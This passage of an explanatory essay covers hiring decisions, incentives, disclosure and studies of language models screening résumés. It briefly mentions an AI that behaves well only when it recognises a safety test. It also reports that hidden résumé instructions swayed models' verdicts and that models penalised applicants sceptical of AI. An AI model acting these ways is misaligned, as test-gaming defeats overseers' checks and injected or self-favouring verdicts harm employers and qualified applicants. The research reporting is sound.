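| Customers' total | 586 | **880** | 725 |
| Applicants' total, minus training costs | 215 | 380 | **575** |

With a fixed pool, the employer preferred strict to standard by 144 to 80. When people respond to the test, it prefers standard. If it switched to standard while the same 520 people were suitable, it would make 224, which is 11 less than at strict. But the switch leads 80 more people to train. At the standard setting, the employer loses 0.4 on average from an unsuitable applicant and gains 0.8 from a suitable one, so each person who trains is worth 1.2 more to it. Together they add 96, which brings the total at standard to 320, compared with 235 at strict.

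This depends on how many people respond. If training costs range from 0 to 1.3, the strict setting produces the original 400 suitable applicants and the original total of 144. The standard setting still does slightly better, with about 460 suitable applicants and a total of 154. If the top of the cost range rises above about 1.35, too few people train to make up for the extra bad hires, and the employer should go back to the strict setting.

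An employer that learns only from past records may never discover this. If it has always used the strict setting, it sees a pool with 520 suitable people, calculates that standard would earn it 224 instead of 235, and keeps strict. If it had started at standard, it would see 600 suitable people, calculate 320 for standard and 296 for strict, and keep standard. Each of these two settings is the best of the three for the pool it produces, but standard earns 85 more. Penn and Patty look for the rule that is best once everyone has responded, which the evaluator can find only if it has some idea of people's costs.

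### New weights for the employer

The employer can build the response into its payoffs. Suppose it starts at the strict setting, with 520 suitable applicants, and considers small changes to its error rates:

- Raising the true positive rate by one percentage point admits 5.2 more suitable people, worth 5.2. It also leads 10 more people to train, each worth 0.76 more to the employer than before. The gain is 12.8, or about 2.5 for each extra suitable person admitted.
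- Raising the false positive rate by one point admits 4.8 more unsuitable people, who cost 9.6. It also leads 10 people to stop training. The loss is 17.2, or about 3.6 for each extra unsuitable person admitted.

The employer's +1 and −2 have in effect become +2.5 and −3.6. Both mistakes matter more because each weakens people's reason to train, but the ratio between them has fallen from 2 to about 1.5. This lowers the threshold for hiring from 67% to 59%. In this pool, 64% of the people the standard setting would add are suitable, so they are now worth hiring.

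The incentive formula also suggests a way to ease the conflict between fairness metrics. In the earlier example with equal error rates, 50% of group A and 30% of group B were suitable. The formula gives those shares if training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2 in group A and from 0 to 2 in group B. A training grant that lowered group B's costs to group A's level would make half of each group suitable, and the company could then have both equal error rates and equal precision. A higher reward for group B would also work. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* points out that institutions often control such stakes, for example by setting fines or benefits. But an employer can hardly pay one group more for the same job, so the grant is more realistic.

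### Aims that discourage people from complying

Adding a constant to both entries for suitable people doesn't change which rule is best when the pool is fixed, but it can when the rule affects how many people are suitable. With the employer's altered table from earlier, in which a good hire counts as 0 and a wrongful rejection as −1, the employer's totals for the three settings are now −285, −280 and −475. Rejecting everybody would give a better total of 0, because nobody would train and there would be no suitable people to turn away. With the original table, rejecting everybody also gives 0, but the standard setting gives 320.

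The table therefore has to describe what the evaluator really wants, including what sort of pool it wants. Penn and Patty write an evaluator's aim as four weights and give these examples:

| Aim | Rightly admitted | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly rejected | Rightly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision, with minimum p | 1 − p | −p | 0 | 0 |
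| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator that wants compliance doesn't care who gets in, as long as people comply. One that wants precision admits people only if their chance of being suitable is above p. The employer is of this second type, since p = 2/3 gives weights of 1/3 and −2/3, which are its +1 and −2 divided by 3. A predatory evaluator wants people to break the rules and be punished for it. A parking company that gets its income from fines comes close to this.

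On a fixed pool, an evaluator that wants accuracy makes the same decisions as one that wants precision with p = 1/2, because their weights differ only by a harmless change. Once people respond to the test, their decisions can be very different, because the evaluator that wants accuracy values rightly rejecting an unsuitable person as much as a good hire, while the one that wants precision gives it no value. In the running example, rejecting all 1,000 applicants gives the employer, the customers and the applicants nothing, but it is the most accurate policy. Nobody trains, so every rejection is correct and accuracy is 100%, compared with 80% at the standard setting.

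Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, prove that the most accurate rule also produces the most compliance only for a vanishingly small set of the possible cost distributions.

### Why an accurate evaluator may admit the lowest scores

In the running example, nobody trains without a reward. In most populations, some people would become suitable anyway, perhaps because they enjoy the work. Rejecting everyone would wrongly reject these people, so an evaluator that cares only about accuracy has a reason to discourage even them from becoming suitable. It can do this by promising to admit people with *low* scores.

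In Penn and Patty's first theorem, people choose only whether to comply, and higher scores are relatively more common among those who do. For any four weights, the best rule then has a single cutoff, and the evaluator admits either everyone above it or everyone below it. The theorem also holds when the evaluator can admit only a limited share of people.

In their example, getting in is worth 4, and 16% of people would comply without any incentive. These are the most accurate rules of each kind:

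| | Admit high scores | Admit low scores |
|---|---|---|
| People who comply | 91% | 7% |
| Rightly admitted | 82% | about 0% |
| Wrongly admitted | 5% | 6% |
| Wrongly rejected | 9% | 7% |
| Rightly rejected | 3% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 85% | **87%** |

People are hardest to classify when half of them comply, because the evaluator then has only the noisy scores to rely on. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by getting more people to make the same choice. If it rejected everyone in this example, it would be wrong about the 16% who comply anyway. By admitting the lowest scores, it wrongly admits 6% of people but reduces the share who comply to 7%, so it makes mistakes about only 13%. This works only if people believe the evaluator will keep its promise to admit the lowest scores. Once they have made their choices, it could raise its accuracy from 87% to 93% by breaking that promise and rejecting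 everyone.

With the employer's payoffs, the rule that admits high scores earns 72 per 100 people and the rule that admits low scores loses 12, so choosing the second gives up 84 for two percentage points of accuracy. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) had already proved the result for accuracy, with an example in which admitting low scores is right 80.1% of the time and admitting high scores 78.7%. The gain is small in both examples, and no employer would announce such a rule. The more serious worry is that an evaluator that maximizes only accuracy might encourage training in a group that finds it easy and discourage it in a group that finds it hard, which would widen the gap between them even though the evaluator has the same aim for both.

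The second theorem gives three conditions under which the evaluator never gains by admitting only low scores:

- A rightly admitted person is worth at least as much to it as a wrongly admitted one.
- A wrongly rejected person is worth at least as much to it as a rightly rejected one.
- For suitable people, unsuitable people or both, the right decision is worth at least as much to it as the wrong one.

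The first two conditions mean that, whatever the decision, the evaluator likes facing a suitable person at least as much as an unsuitable one. Accuracy violates the second, because it gives 0 for rejecting a suitable person and 1 for rejecting an unsuitable one. The predatory aim and the employer's altered table, with −1 for a wrongful rejection, violate it too. Compliance, precision and the employer's original table meet all three conditions. Penn and Patty show that none of the conditions can be dropped, by constructing cases in which an evaluator that violates just one of them does best by admitting people with low scores.

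Even when an evaluator's payoffs meet every condition of the theorem, the evaluator may have reason to reject a whole group. If training costs in one group ranged from 0 to 3, the employer would lose money on that group at each of the three settings and would do better to reject everyone in it.

### What cheating changes

Penn and Patty then add a third choice, cheating, which is easier than complying and raises people's scores without making them suitable. For example, a weak applicant might have a chatbot write the cover letter. A single cutoff may then no longer be best. They prove in their third theorem that the best rule has at most two cutoffs for normal distributions of scores and some similar ones. With two cutoffs, the evaluator admits either only the people who score between them or only the people who score outside them.

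In one example, cheating costs 40% as much as complying and produces scores almost as high. The table compares the most accurate single cutoff with a rule that rejects only a middle band. The chances of admission follow from the example's distributions:

| | Single cutoff | Reject the middle band |
|---|---|---|
| People who comply | 65% | 63% |
| People who cheat | 35% | 21% |
| Chance of admission after complying | 81% | 78% |
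| Chance of admission after cheating | 74% | 72% |
| Chance of admission after doing neither | 13% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 62% |

With a single cutoff, cheating raises a person's chance of admission by 61 percentage points. When the evaluator also admits very low scores, cheating raises it by only 14 points, and many people no longer cheat. But the evaluator then admits most of the people who did nothing. In another example, where few people would comply anyway, the evaluator gains a point of accuracy by admitting only a narrow middle band of scores, which leads 18% of people to cheat.

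These gains are tiny, and an applicant rejected with a higher score than someone who got in would have good reason to complain. Penn and Patty mention that a cutoff combined with a lottery for scarce places can also deter cheating, though with some loss of efficiency. According to a note in Penn's paper, a 2026 version of *Classification in Equilibrium* extends the results to any number of behaviours.

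### When effort changes only appearances

An older line of research, called strategic classification after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, covers a different response. According to Penn and Patty, each person in these models is suitable or unsuitable from the start, and effort changes only what the evaluator sees.

Suppose the company normally sets a pass mark of 70 on a test. Coaching costs 0.05 per point and doesn't make anyone better at the job. Since a job is worth 1, people will pay for up to 20 points, so everyone with a true score of 50 or more can now pass. If the company raises the pass mark to 90, the same 440 people get in as before coaching, and the employer and the customers keep their original totals of 80 and 520. But someone with a true score of 75 now has to buy 15 points. If the 440 people's true scores are spread evenly from 70 to 90, they pay 0.5 each on average,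 and the applicants' total falls from 440 to 220.

Milli and colleagues studied this problem in 2019. They use "social burden" to mean the effort or money that suitable people must spend to get in, and they show that an evaluator that protects itself by being stricter gains but increases this burden. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* adds that, under the field's standard assumptions, the best rule for the evaluator makes a burden of this kind as large as possible. The paper also gives a reason to doubt those assumptions. Perfectly informed and rational people would leave sudden gaps in the data, such as nobody scoring between 70 and 90 in the example, but researchers often don't find such gaps.

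At the standard setting, applicants spent a total of 180 on training, and 600 people became suitable. Here they spend 220 on coaching, and nobody becomes suitable. An evaluator that sees scores rise after announcing its rule has to find out whether applicants trained or were coached, because raising the pass mark is a sensible response to coaching but may discourage training.

### Gaming, correcting errors and improving

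Companies and public agencies often refuse to explain how they judge people, on the grounds that applicants would "game the system". The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this word covers too much. They call it gaming only when people get a favourable decision they don't deserve. People can also use what they learn to correct an evaluator's mistake about them, or to become suitable. With the payoffs from the running example, and before subtracting the cost of the person's effort, the three responses have these effects:

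| | Before | After | Employer | Applicant | Customers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Rightly rejected | Wrongly admitted | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correcting an error | Wrongly rejected | Rightly admitted | +1 | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Real improvement | Rightly rejected | Rightly admitted | +1 | +1 | +2 | +4 |

The same action can belong in different rows. If the software looks for the word "programming", a good programmer who changes "coding" to "programming" is correcting an error, while someone who can't program but makes the same change is gaming the test. An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test is also gaming.

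Whether openness helps therefore depends on what share of the extra people it lets in are suitable. The employer gains if more than two thirds of them are, and the three parties together gain if more than one third are. These are the same as their thresholds for hiring, because openness in effect admits another group of people. If half of the extra people are suitable, the employer does better by keeping its criteria secret, even though secrecy makes the three parties worse off overall.

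Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone who is supposed to act for others has aims of their own. Cofone and Strandburg argue that evaluators, even in private companies, are to some degree agents of the public, because anti-discrimination laws and other regulations give them public duties. The conflict can be worse at a benefits agency than in hiring. An agency that pays for every approved claim loses money when claimants correct its errors, so it may oppose openness even if nobody would game the system.

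They also set out four conditions that all have to hold before disclosure can cause serious gaming:

1. The evaluator's criteria are an imperfect substitute for what it really wants to know.
2. The information is about something people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change makes them look more suitable without making them so, or correcting a mistake about them.

Applicants can't change their age, their criminal record, or the data used to train a company's software, so the company could reveal a lot about these things without helping anyone cheat. New York City doesn't disclose how its school admissions lottery works, partly because officials fear that parents would game it, even though each child's chances depend on priority rules and a random number.

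### Testing the argument for secrecy

Secrecy can harm the employer too, because people can't respond to an incentive they don't know about. Suppose the company hides its criteria, and half the applicants assume that training won't affect their chances, so only half as many people train. The company's best setting is then the strict one again, and it makes 38. It would make 320 at the standard setting if everyone knew that training improves their chances.

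Gaming is also more damaging than it looks from the table of responses. Each person who gets in by gaming lowers the employer's payoff by 2, and if unsuitable people are more likely to get in, others have less reason to train. At the standard setting, openness is no longer better for the employer once gaming raises the false positive rate from 20% to about 33%. An evaluator that expects more gaming than that has an argument for secrecy, but it should have to justify that expectation.

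Some research finds that openness can help evaluators even by their own standards. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that making an algorithm transparent may improve its predictions even when gaming takes little effort. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* finds that revealing part of a rule can raise accuracy by helping qualified people pass without letting unqualified people through. An evaluator can also share sensitive details with an auditor but not with applicants.

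The other common excuse is trade secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a company may need protection from competitors who would copy its software without paying to develop it, but they find the argument much weaker when a government has already paid for the development under a contract.

### Lopsided errors as a warning sign

Outsiders need to be able to tell whether an evaluator's secrecy is justified or self-serving. Cofone and Strandburg propose that evaluators with important public effects should always publish how often they make each kind of mistake, overall and for each group. Publishing these rates doesn't help anyone game the system or copy the software. If one kind of mistake is much more common than the other, or the rates differ strongly between groups, a court or regulator should presume that more disclosure is needed unless the evaluator can justify the difference.

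They reason that self-interested evaluators try hardest to avoid the mistakes that others will blame them for. Officials may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining people unnecessarily, because the public is more likely to notice the first mistake. The running example, with its original fixed pool, shows the same pattern. At strict, the employer's favourite setting, the software misjudges 40% of suitable people but only 8% of unsuitable ones. Compared with standard, strict leaves the applicants and customers 240 worse off and the employer 64 better off, so the warning is justified. When people respond to the rule, the warning doesn't apply, because a selfish employer chooses standard, which has the highest three-party sum and error rates of 20% for both groups.

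Lopsided errors can be a misleading sign, however. If the job is driving a bus and bad drivers crash, the strict setting is best for the three parties together, and the company should be able to defend its lopsided errors by pointing to the crashes. Balanced errors can also hide a problem. The law firm that recruits on the golf course might make few mistakes of either kind by its own definition of a good lawyer, while turning away many people whom society would call competent. Cofone and Strandburg want to measure errors against socially preferred criteria, which requires somebody to decide what those criteria are.

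Because the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing, evaluators may also be able to manipulate the figures. At the strict setting, the company rejects 712 people, of whom 160 are suitable. If it assumed that only 36 were, it could report that it rejects 13% of suitable people instead of 40%. A duty to publish error rates therefore needs to come with independent evidence about rejected applicants, for example from admitting some applicants at random.

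## Language models that screen job applicants

The screening software in the running example gives each applicant a probability, and the company sets the threshold. Many employers now instead give a job description and a résumé to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and ask it whether to invite the applicant to an interview. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring.

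When a language model screens applicants, the four outcomes stay the same, but it is harder to know how much each one counts in its verdicts. Employers usually don't tell the model how much worse it is to hire a bad applicant than to reject a good one, so its verdicts depend on a trade-off that nobody chose. A verdict can also change when someone rewords the question or reorders the résumés. And because many employers may use the same model, an applicant it misjudges at one company may get the same wrong verdict at others.

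### Testing a model with applications of known quality

An employer can't see how the people it rejected would have done. An auditor can avoid this problem by making up the applications, because the auditor then knows which ones are better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, start with a real job advert and list its required and preferred qualifications. A language model writes a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. It then writes a weaker version missing one to three of them, and a stronger version with one to three preferred qualifications added. A sound screener should always pick the better résumé of a pair. Other pairs have the same qualifications in different words, with different signs of race and gender. A sound screener should decline to choose between these.

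The researchers collected 186 adverts and tested nine models. Five of them picked the better résumé this often (the ranges cover résumés written by two different models):

| | Résumés differ by one qualification | Résumés differ by three | Share of errors where the model picked the weaker résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
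| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |

When a model gives the only interview slot to the weaker applicant, it wrongly rejects one person and may wrongly admit another. Most models rarely did this. For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose. A refusal takes some of a recruiter's time if the recruiter then reads both résumés, but it harms a good applicant if the company treats it as a rejection.

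When the applicants were equally good, most models still chose one over the other in more than 10% of pairs. Some cited better formatting, though the formatting was nearly the same. This doesn't hurt the employer, but it denies the other applicant a chance for no reason. When the researchers forced a choice, the models generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

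All nine models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and the larger, newer models in the test did better, so current error rates are probably lower. But the test was fairly easy. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average with real résumés from a Reddit forum. An applicant with every listed qualification also may not be good at the job.

An auditor can use the same kind of test to work out a model's implied weights. Suppose the auditor writes 200 applications that meet a job's requirements and 200 that don't, and the model passes 180 of the suitable applications and 70 of the unsuitable ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 35%. With the 1,000 applicants in the running example, it would admit 360 suitable and 210 unsuitable people. The employer's total would be −60, compared with 144 at the strict setting.

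The auditor then looks at the applications that only just passed. Suppose 12 are suitable and 18 are not. Each suitable test application represents two of the 400 suitable people in the real pool, and each unsuitable one represents three of the 600 unsuitable people, so these applications represent 24 suitable people and 54 unsuitable ones. The model therefore acts as if a bad hire did 24/54, or 0.44, times as much harm as a good hire does good. The employer puts that ratio at 2, so it should raise the pass mark until about two thirds of the people who only just pass are suitable. The remedy is the same whether the model is lenient or just bad at spotting weak applicants near the pass mark.

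### How the question changes the verdict

Finding the applications that only just passed requires a score, but a model's scores don't always match its verdicts. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026) used Castleman and colleagues' method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They asked four models to judge the résumés in six ways: a yes-or-no answer, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

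Changes in qualifications affected scores out of 100 the most and yes-or-no verdicts the least. When a software engineer's résumé lacked three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 lowered the average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the résumé every time. That is a wrongful admission under the company's requirements, and the employer pays for the interview or the bad hire.

Roy and colleagues also found the score that best separates each model's yeses from its noes. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that keeps a pass mark of 60 when it switches models may therefore change how strict it is without noticing.

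Asking a model to compare two résumés creates a different problem, because their order affects its choice. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Picking the weaker résumé can swap a suitable applicant for an unsuitable one. With the payoffs in the running example, a swap lowers the employer's payoff by 3 and the customers' by 3. The applicants' total doesn't change if any job is worth +1 to the person who gets it, because one person gains what the other loses. An employer can reduce the effect of order by asking twice, with the résumés reversed the second time.

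Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three sets of prompts, so exact wording may matter less than the form of the question. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found little difference on average, though individual scores could diverge sharply. One model gave the same IT résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another, while other cases went the opposite way. That looks more like noise than prejudice, but an applicant who scores 55 may still miss the shortlist.

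The researchers also tested résumés containing hidden instructions to the model, and these instructions often changed its verdict. Clearly separating the applicant's text from the employer's instructions helped with some models but not all.

### Rewards for things unrelated to the job

Many applicants now write their cover letters with a language model, and the employer's model may score letters by some models higher than letters by others. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the models were given only the letters, the same candidate scored 0.45 points above average with a letter by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.53 below average with one by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop.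 When the models were also given the CV, the gaps shrank, and the most favoured letters gained only about 0.12 points.

To measure the effect on hiring, the researchers split each set of candidates into a stronger and a weaker half by their CVs alone. They gave the stronger half letters written by one model and the weaker half letters written by another. Scoring noise alone moved about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. With the worst pair of models, the difference between the letters moved out another 1.8 candidates.

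If the weaker candidates count as unsuitable, those 1.8 swaps lower the employer's and the customers' totals by 5.4 each, and the applicants' total again stays the same. Pagan and colleagues argue that the burden falls mostly on the stronger candidates. An employer can still catch a weak candidate at the interview, but a strong one who never gets an interview can't find out why. People who can't afford a paid model are the most at risk. The study paired real CVs with jobs the candidates hadn't applied for, so the size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain.

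Employers can reduce the preference for some writers over others through their choice of screening model, because the models differed a lot. When given both CV and letter, the models scored from 6.3 to 14.9 on an index of how unevenly they ranked the 11 writers. Most of the preference came from measurable features, above all how closely a letter echoed the job advert.

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, found that models also favour applicants with certain attitudes to AI. They rewrote the introduction of each of 566 real résumés in four ways: the applicant trusted AI, used it pragmatically, didn't mention it, or was sceptical, knowing it well but insisting on checking its work. Seven models then compared versions of the same résumé, and all seven preferred each of the other versions to the sceptical one. With GPT-4o, for example, the pragmatic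 version's win rate against the sceptical one was 79 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The trusting version didn't consistently beat the pragmatic one, so the models' main fault is that they penalise caution about AI.

Both versions describe an equally qualified person. If there is one post, the model turns away one suitable applicant and hires another, so the total for each party stays the same. Third parties could be harmed later if cautious people are better at some part of the job. Mao and colleagues simulated company boards voting on 154 proposals, some with a fatal flaw. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%, and both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. The additional flawed approvals would harm shareholders and customers. But the board members were copies of GPT-4o playing a role, so the experiment shows how the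 harm could arise, not how large it would be among people. When different candidates competed, attitudes also had a limited effect compared with real differences in qualifications.

### When five employers make the same mistake

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, as the company in the running example does at the standard setting. If their mistakes are independent, a suitable applicant who applies to all five has a 0.2⁵ chance of being rejected by all of them, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same model with identical inputs, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, so the chance is 2,000 in 10,000.

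Real employers are somewhere in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared a sample of the ratings with people's. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models had more similar errors, and the researchers' regression implies a correlation of about 0.74 for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these correlations give:

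| | Rejected by all five, per 10,000 suitable applicants | Out of the 400 suitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 3 | 0.1 |
| Five models, correlation 0.65 | about 435 | 17 |
| Five models, correlation 0.74 | about 600 | 24 |
| One model, identical inputs | 2,000 | 80 |

Using five different models instead of one shared model thus removes most of the harm, but still shuts out over a hundred times as many people as independent mistakes would. The true figure may be lower, because a mistake in the human ratings looks like an error shared by every model, and because employers write different adverts and prompts.

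None of the payoff tables used so far reflects this harm. The five employers make a total of 400 wrongful rejections in every row, so the totals for employers, applicants and customers don't change, and neither do accuracy and the true positive rate. These measures count each decision separately, but an applicant can take only one job. If the first offer is worth 1 and further offers are worth nothing, the 400 suitable applicants get almost 400 in total when mistakes are independent, 383 with a correlation of 0.65, and 320 with one shared model. A planner therefore has to add up outcomes by applicant rather than by decision.

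A reasonable counterargument is that a shared model may change who gets hired without reducing how many people do, because employers with a post to fill move down the list when their favourite goes elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with 60 applicants and 30 posts. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found work got employers they liked better, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. But employers hired fewer of the best applicants than they did with a mixture of models. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company, since the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

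Even in this market, sending more applications helps less when all employers use the same model. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. The people at the bottom of the shared list lose out repeatedly, which makes the harm worse if one long spell of unemployment hurts more than several short ones.

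Bone and colleagues studied which groups of applicants nearly all models reject. They tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for the same job. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

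That rise is less alarming than it sounds, because Bone and colleagues attribute most of it to better agreement about qualifications. Every choice had a loser, so ten perfect judges would all reject the same half of the applicants. The gap between age groups is harder to defend, because the researchers gave the same résumés different graduation dates. Among older applicants, 20.1% were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Human employers discriminate too, but a large earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues found that they differ widely in how much. An older applicant has less reason to hope that the next employer will be fairer if that employer's model has the same bias.

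Asking several models and averaging their scores is a natural remedy, but it does little about errors they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their biases. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Applied to Kim and colleagues' typical figure of 0.65, the formula makes five models worth about 1.4. If every judge has the same bias against older applicants, averaging won't reduce it at all.

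### Referring a case to a person

A screener can admit an applicant, reject them, or abstain and pass the application to a person. Abstaining is worthwhile when the harm from the mistakes it avoids outweighs the burden of the review.

Suppose a review costs c and the reviewer is always right. Let p again be the applicant's chance of being suitable, G the gain from a good hire and L the loss from a bad one. Compared with rejection, a review gains p × G and costs c. Compared with admission, it avoids an expected loss of (1 − p) × L and costs c. The employer should therefore refer the applicant when

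c/G < p < 1 − c/L.

With G = 1, L = 2 and a review cost of 0.2, the employer should refer everyone whose chance is between 20% and 90%. If a review costs more than GL/(G + L), which is 2/3 here, it should refer no one.

In the running example, the groups with average chances of 83%, 53% and 29% fall in this range. Reviewing all 650 people in these groups costs 130 and finds 380 suitable ones, which raises the employer's total to 250, from 144 at the strict setting without reviews. The customers' total rises from 432 to 760. The employer would still reject the last 350 people, because reviewing them would cost 70 and the 20 suitable people among them would bring it only 20. But a rightful admission is worth 4 to the three parties together, so reviewing these people would produce a combined gain of 80 − 70 = 10. An employer that pays for every review and counts only its own gains therefore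 refers too few people.

Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range of applicants the employer should refer to them. Suppose a review costs only 0.1, but the reviewer passes 90% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable ones. The employer should then refer applicants whose chance of being suitable is between about 27% and 89%, instead of the 10% to 95% that would apply if the reviewer made no mistakes. This assumes that the reviewer judges independently of the model. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which a model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people checking them. A company that wants an independent second opinion should probably hide the model's recommendation from the reviewer.

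Abstaining also helps only if the model abstains in the right cases. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on invented answers to interview questions, using four methods to advance the candidate, turn the candidate down or defer. On 216 answers kept back for the final test, the results were:

| Method | Share decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
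| Score each criterion from 1 to 4 | 71.3% | 1.95% |
| Classify the evidence as good, bad or missing | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Also check that quotations are real | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| Also require the same decision when the answer is reworded | 85.2% | 3.8% |

The rewording check deferred 11 more answers, of which ten had agreed with the reference judgements and one was an unsupported recommendation to advance. If such a mistake is a loss of 2 to the employer, the check is worthwhile only when the loss from each review is below 2/11, or about 0.18. In an earlier round, the same check deferred 26 answers and caught ten unsupported recommendations to advance and one to reject, so it would have been worthwhile at a loss of up to 0.81 per review. The reference judgements came mostly from AI-assisted labelling, so Alsayed treats a disagreement with them as a sign of a possible error, not proof.

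### When applicants use AI too

Employers used to learn something about applicants from the effort that went into a cover letter. With AI, a good letter takes little effort. According to Pagan and colleagues, Galdin and Silbert studied the job site Freelancer.com and found that widespread AI writing led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. But AI can also help applicants explain what they are good at. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which an older kind of writing assistance increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

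Qian and Yu argue that the main problem arises when some people are much better than others at polishing an application. If polishing added the same number of points to everyone's score, the employer could just raise the pass mark, as in the coaching example. Differences in polishing ability are harder to correct for, because the employer can't tell whether a good application comes from skill at the job or skill with AI.

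Suppose applicants have identical work histories, but half have a true skill of 70 and half of 50. Each sends in a portfolio that the employer scores, and can inflate the score at a cost of (points added / polishing ability)². A job is worth 1, so nobody adds more points than their ability. If abilities are spread evenly over the range shown, these shares of each group pass:

| Polishing ability | Pass mark | Skilled applicants | Less skilled applicants |
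|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 65 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 to 100 | 65 | 100% | 85% |
| 0 to 100 | 110 | 60% | 40% |
| 0 to 100 | 155 | 15% | 0% |

A pass mark of 65 works perfectly when applicants' abilities hardly differ but is nearly useless when they differ a lot. A pass mark of 155 still keeps out every less skilled applicant, but it also fails most of the skilled ones, and those who pass spend an average of 85% of the job's value on polishing their applications.

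Qian and Yu prove that as the differences in polishing ability grow, no hiring rule, however complicated, can gain much from application materials. When applicants' costs are counted, the best rule comes close to hiring on credentials and work history alone. To capture the remaining benefit, they propose that the employer admit people with strong records without asking for a portfolio, and give some people with weaker records the option of qualifying through a demanding one.

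An employer that considers only the quality of its hires has no reason to prefer one of two rules that pick the same people, even if the other makes applicants spend weeks on portfolios. The employer's payoff table doesn't include this wasted effort, which Qian and Yu show can approach the full value of the job to the applicants.

Their result depends on the assumption that, among people with equal records, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job. If the job is mostly working with AI, a polished application might be good evidence of ability. Relying on records also harms people who haven't had a chance to build them. Qian and Yu describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which a firm rejects inexperienced people who would have done well, and a fairly cheap intermediate test gives them another way in.

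When AI makes work easy to polish, it also affects whether people acquire the underlying skill. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models young researchers who choose between studying their field deeply and using AI to produce many papers. Recruiters see the papers and the result of an interview. Everyone with deep knowledge passes the interview, and a share τ of the others fail. If recruiters hire people with many papers who pass, deep study raises a productive researcher's chance of a job by τ. By the earlier rule for training, deep study is worthwhile if the effort it takes is at most τ times the value of the job.

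When papers alone don't justify hiring someone, the model has four stable outcomes, and more than one can exist under the same conditions. In the worst outcome, nobody studies deeply, so passing the interview proves nothing and recruiters hire nobody. A single researcher who studied deeply would look like an AI user who got lucky, so nobody has a reason to do it. When papers alone do justify hiring, recruiters ignore the interview, and researchers again have no reason to study deeply. Pal and Park offer theory and simulations, not data from real departments, but their model gives employers a reason to spend money on better interviews even when the current applicants hardly seem worth the expense.

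### What the law makes employers count

US rules mainly require employers to look at selection rates. The federal four-fifths rule compares these rates between groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that reports selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit doesn't have to cover age, where Bone and colleagues found the clearest gap. Neither rule requires an employer to estimate how many suitable people it rejects or to check whether other employers reject the same people.

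Shared screening software is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. In 2024 the court ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 it let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

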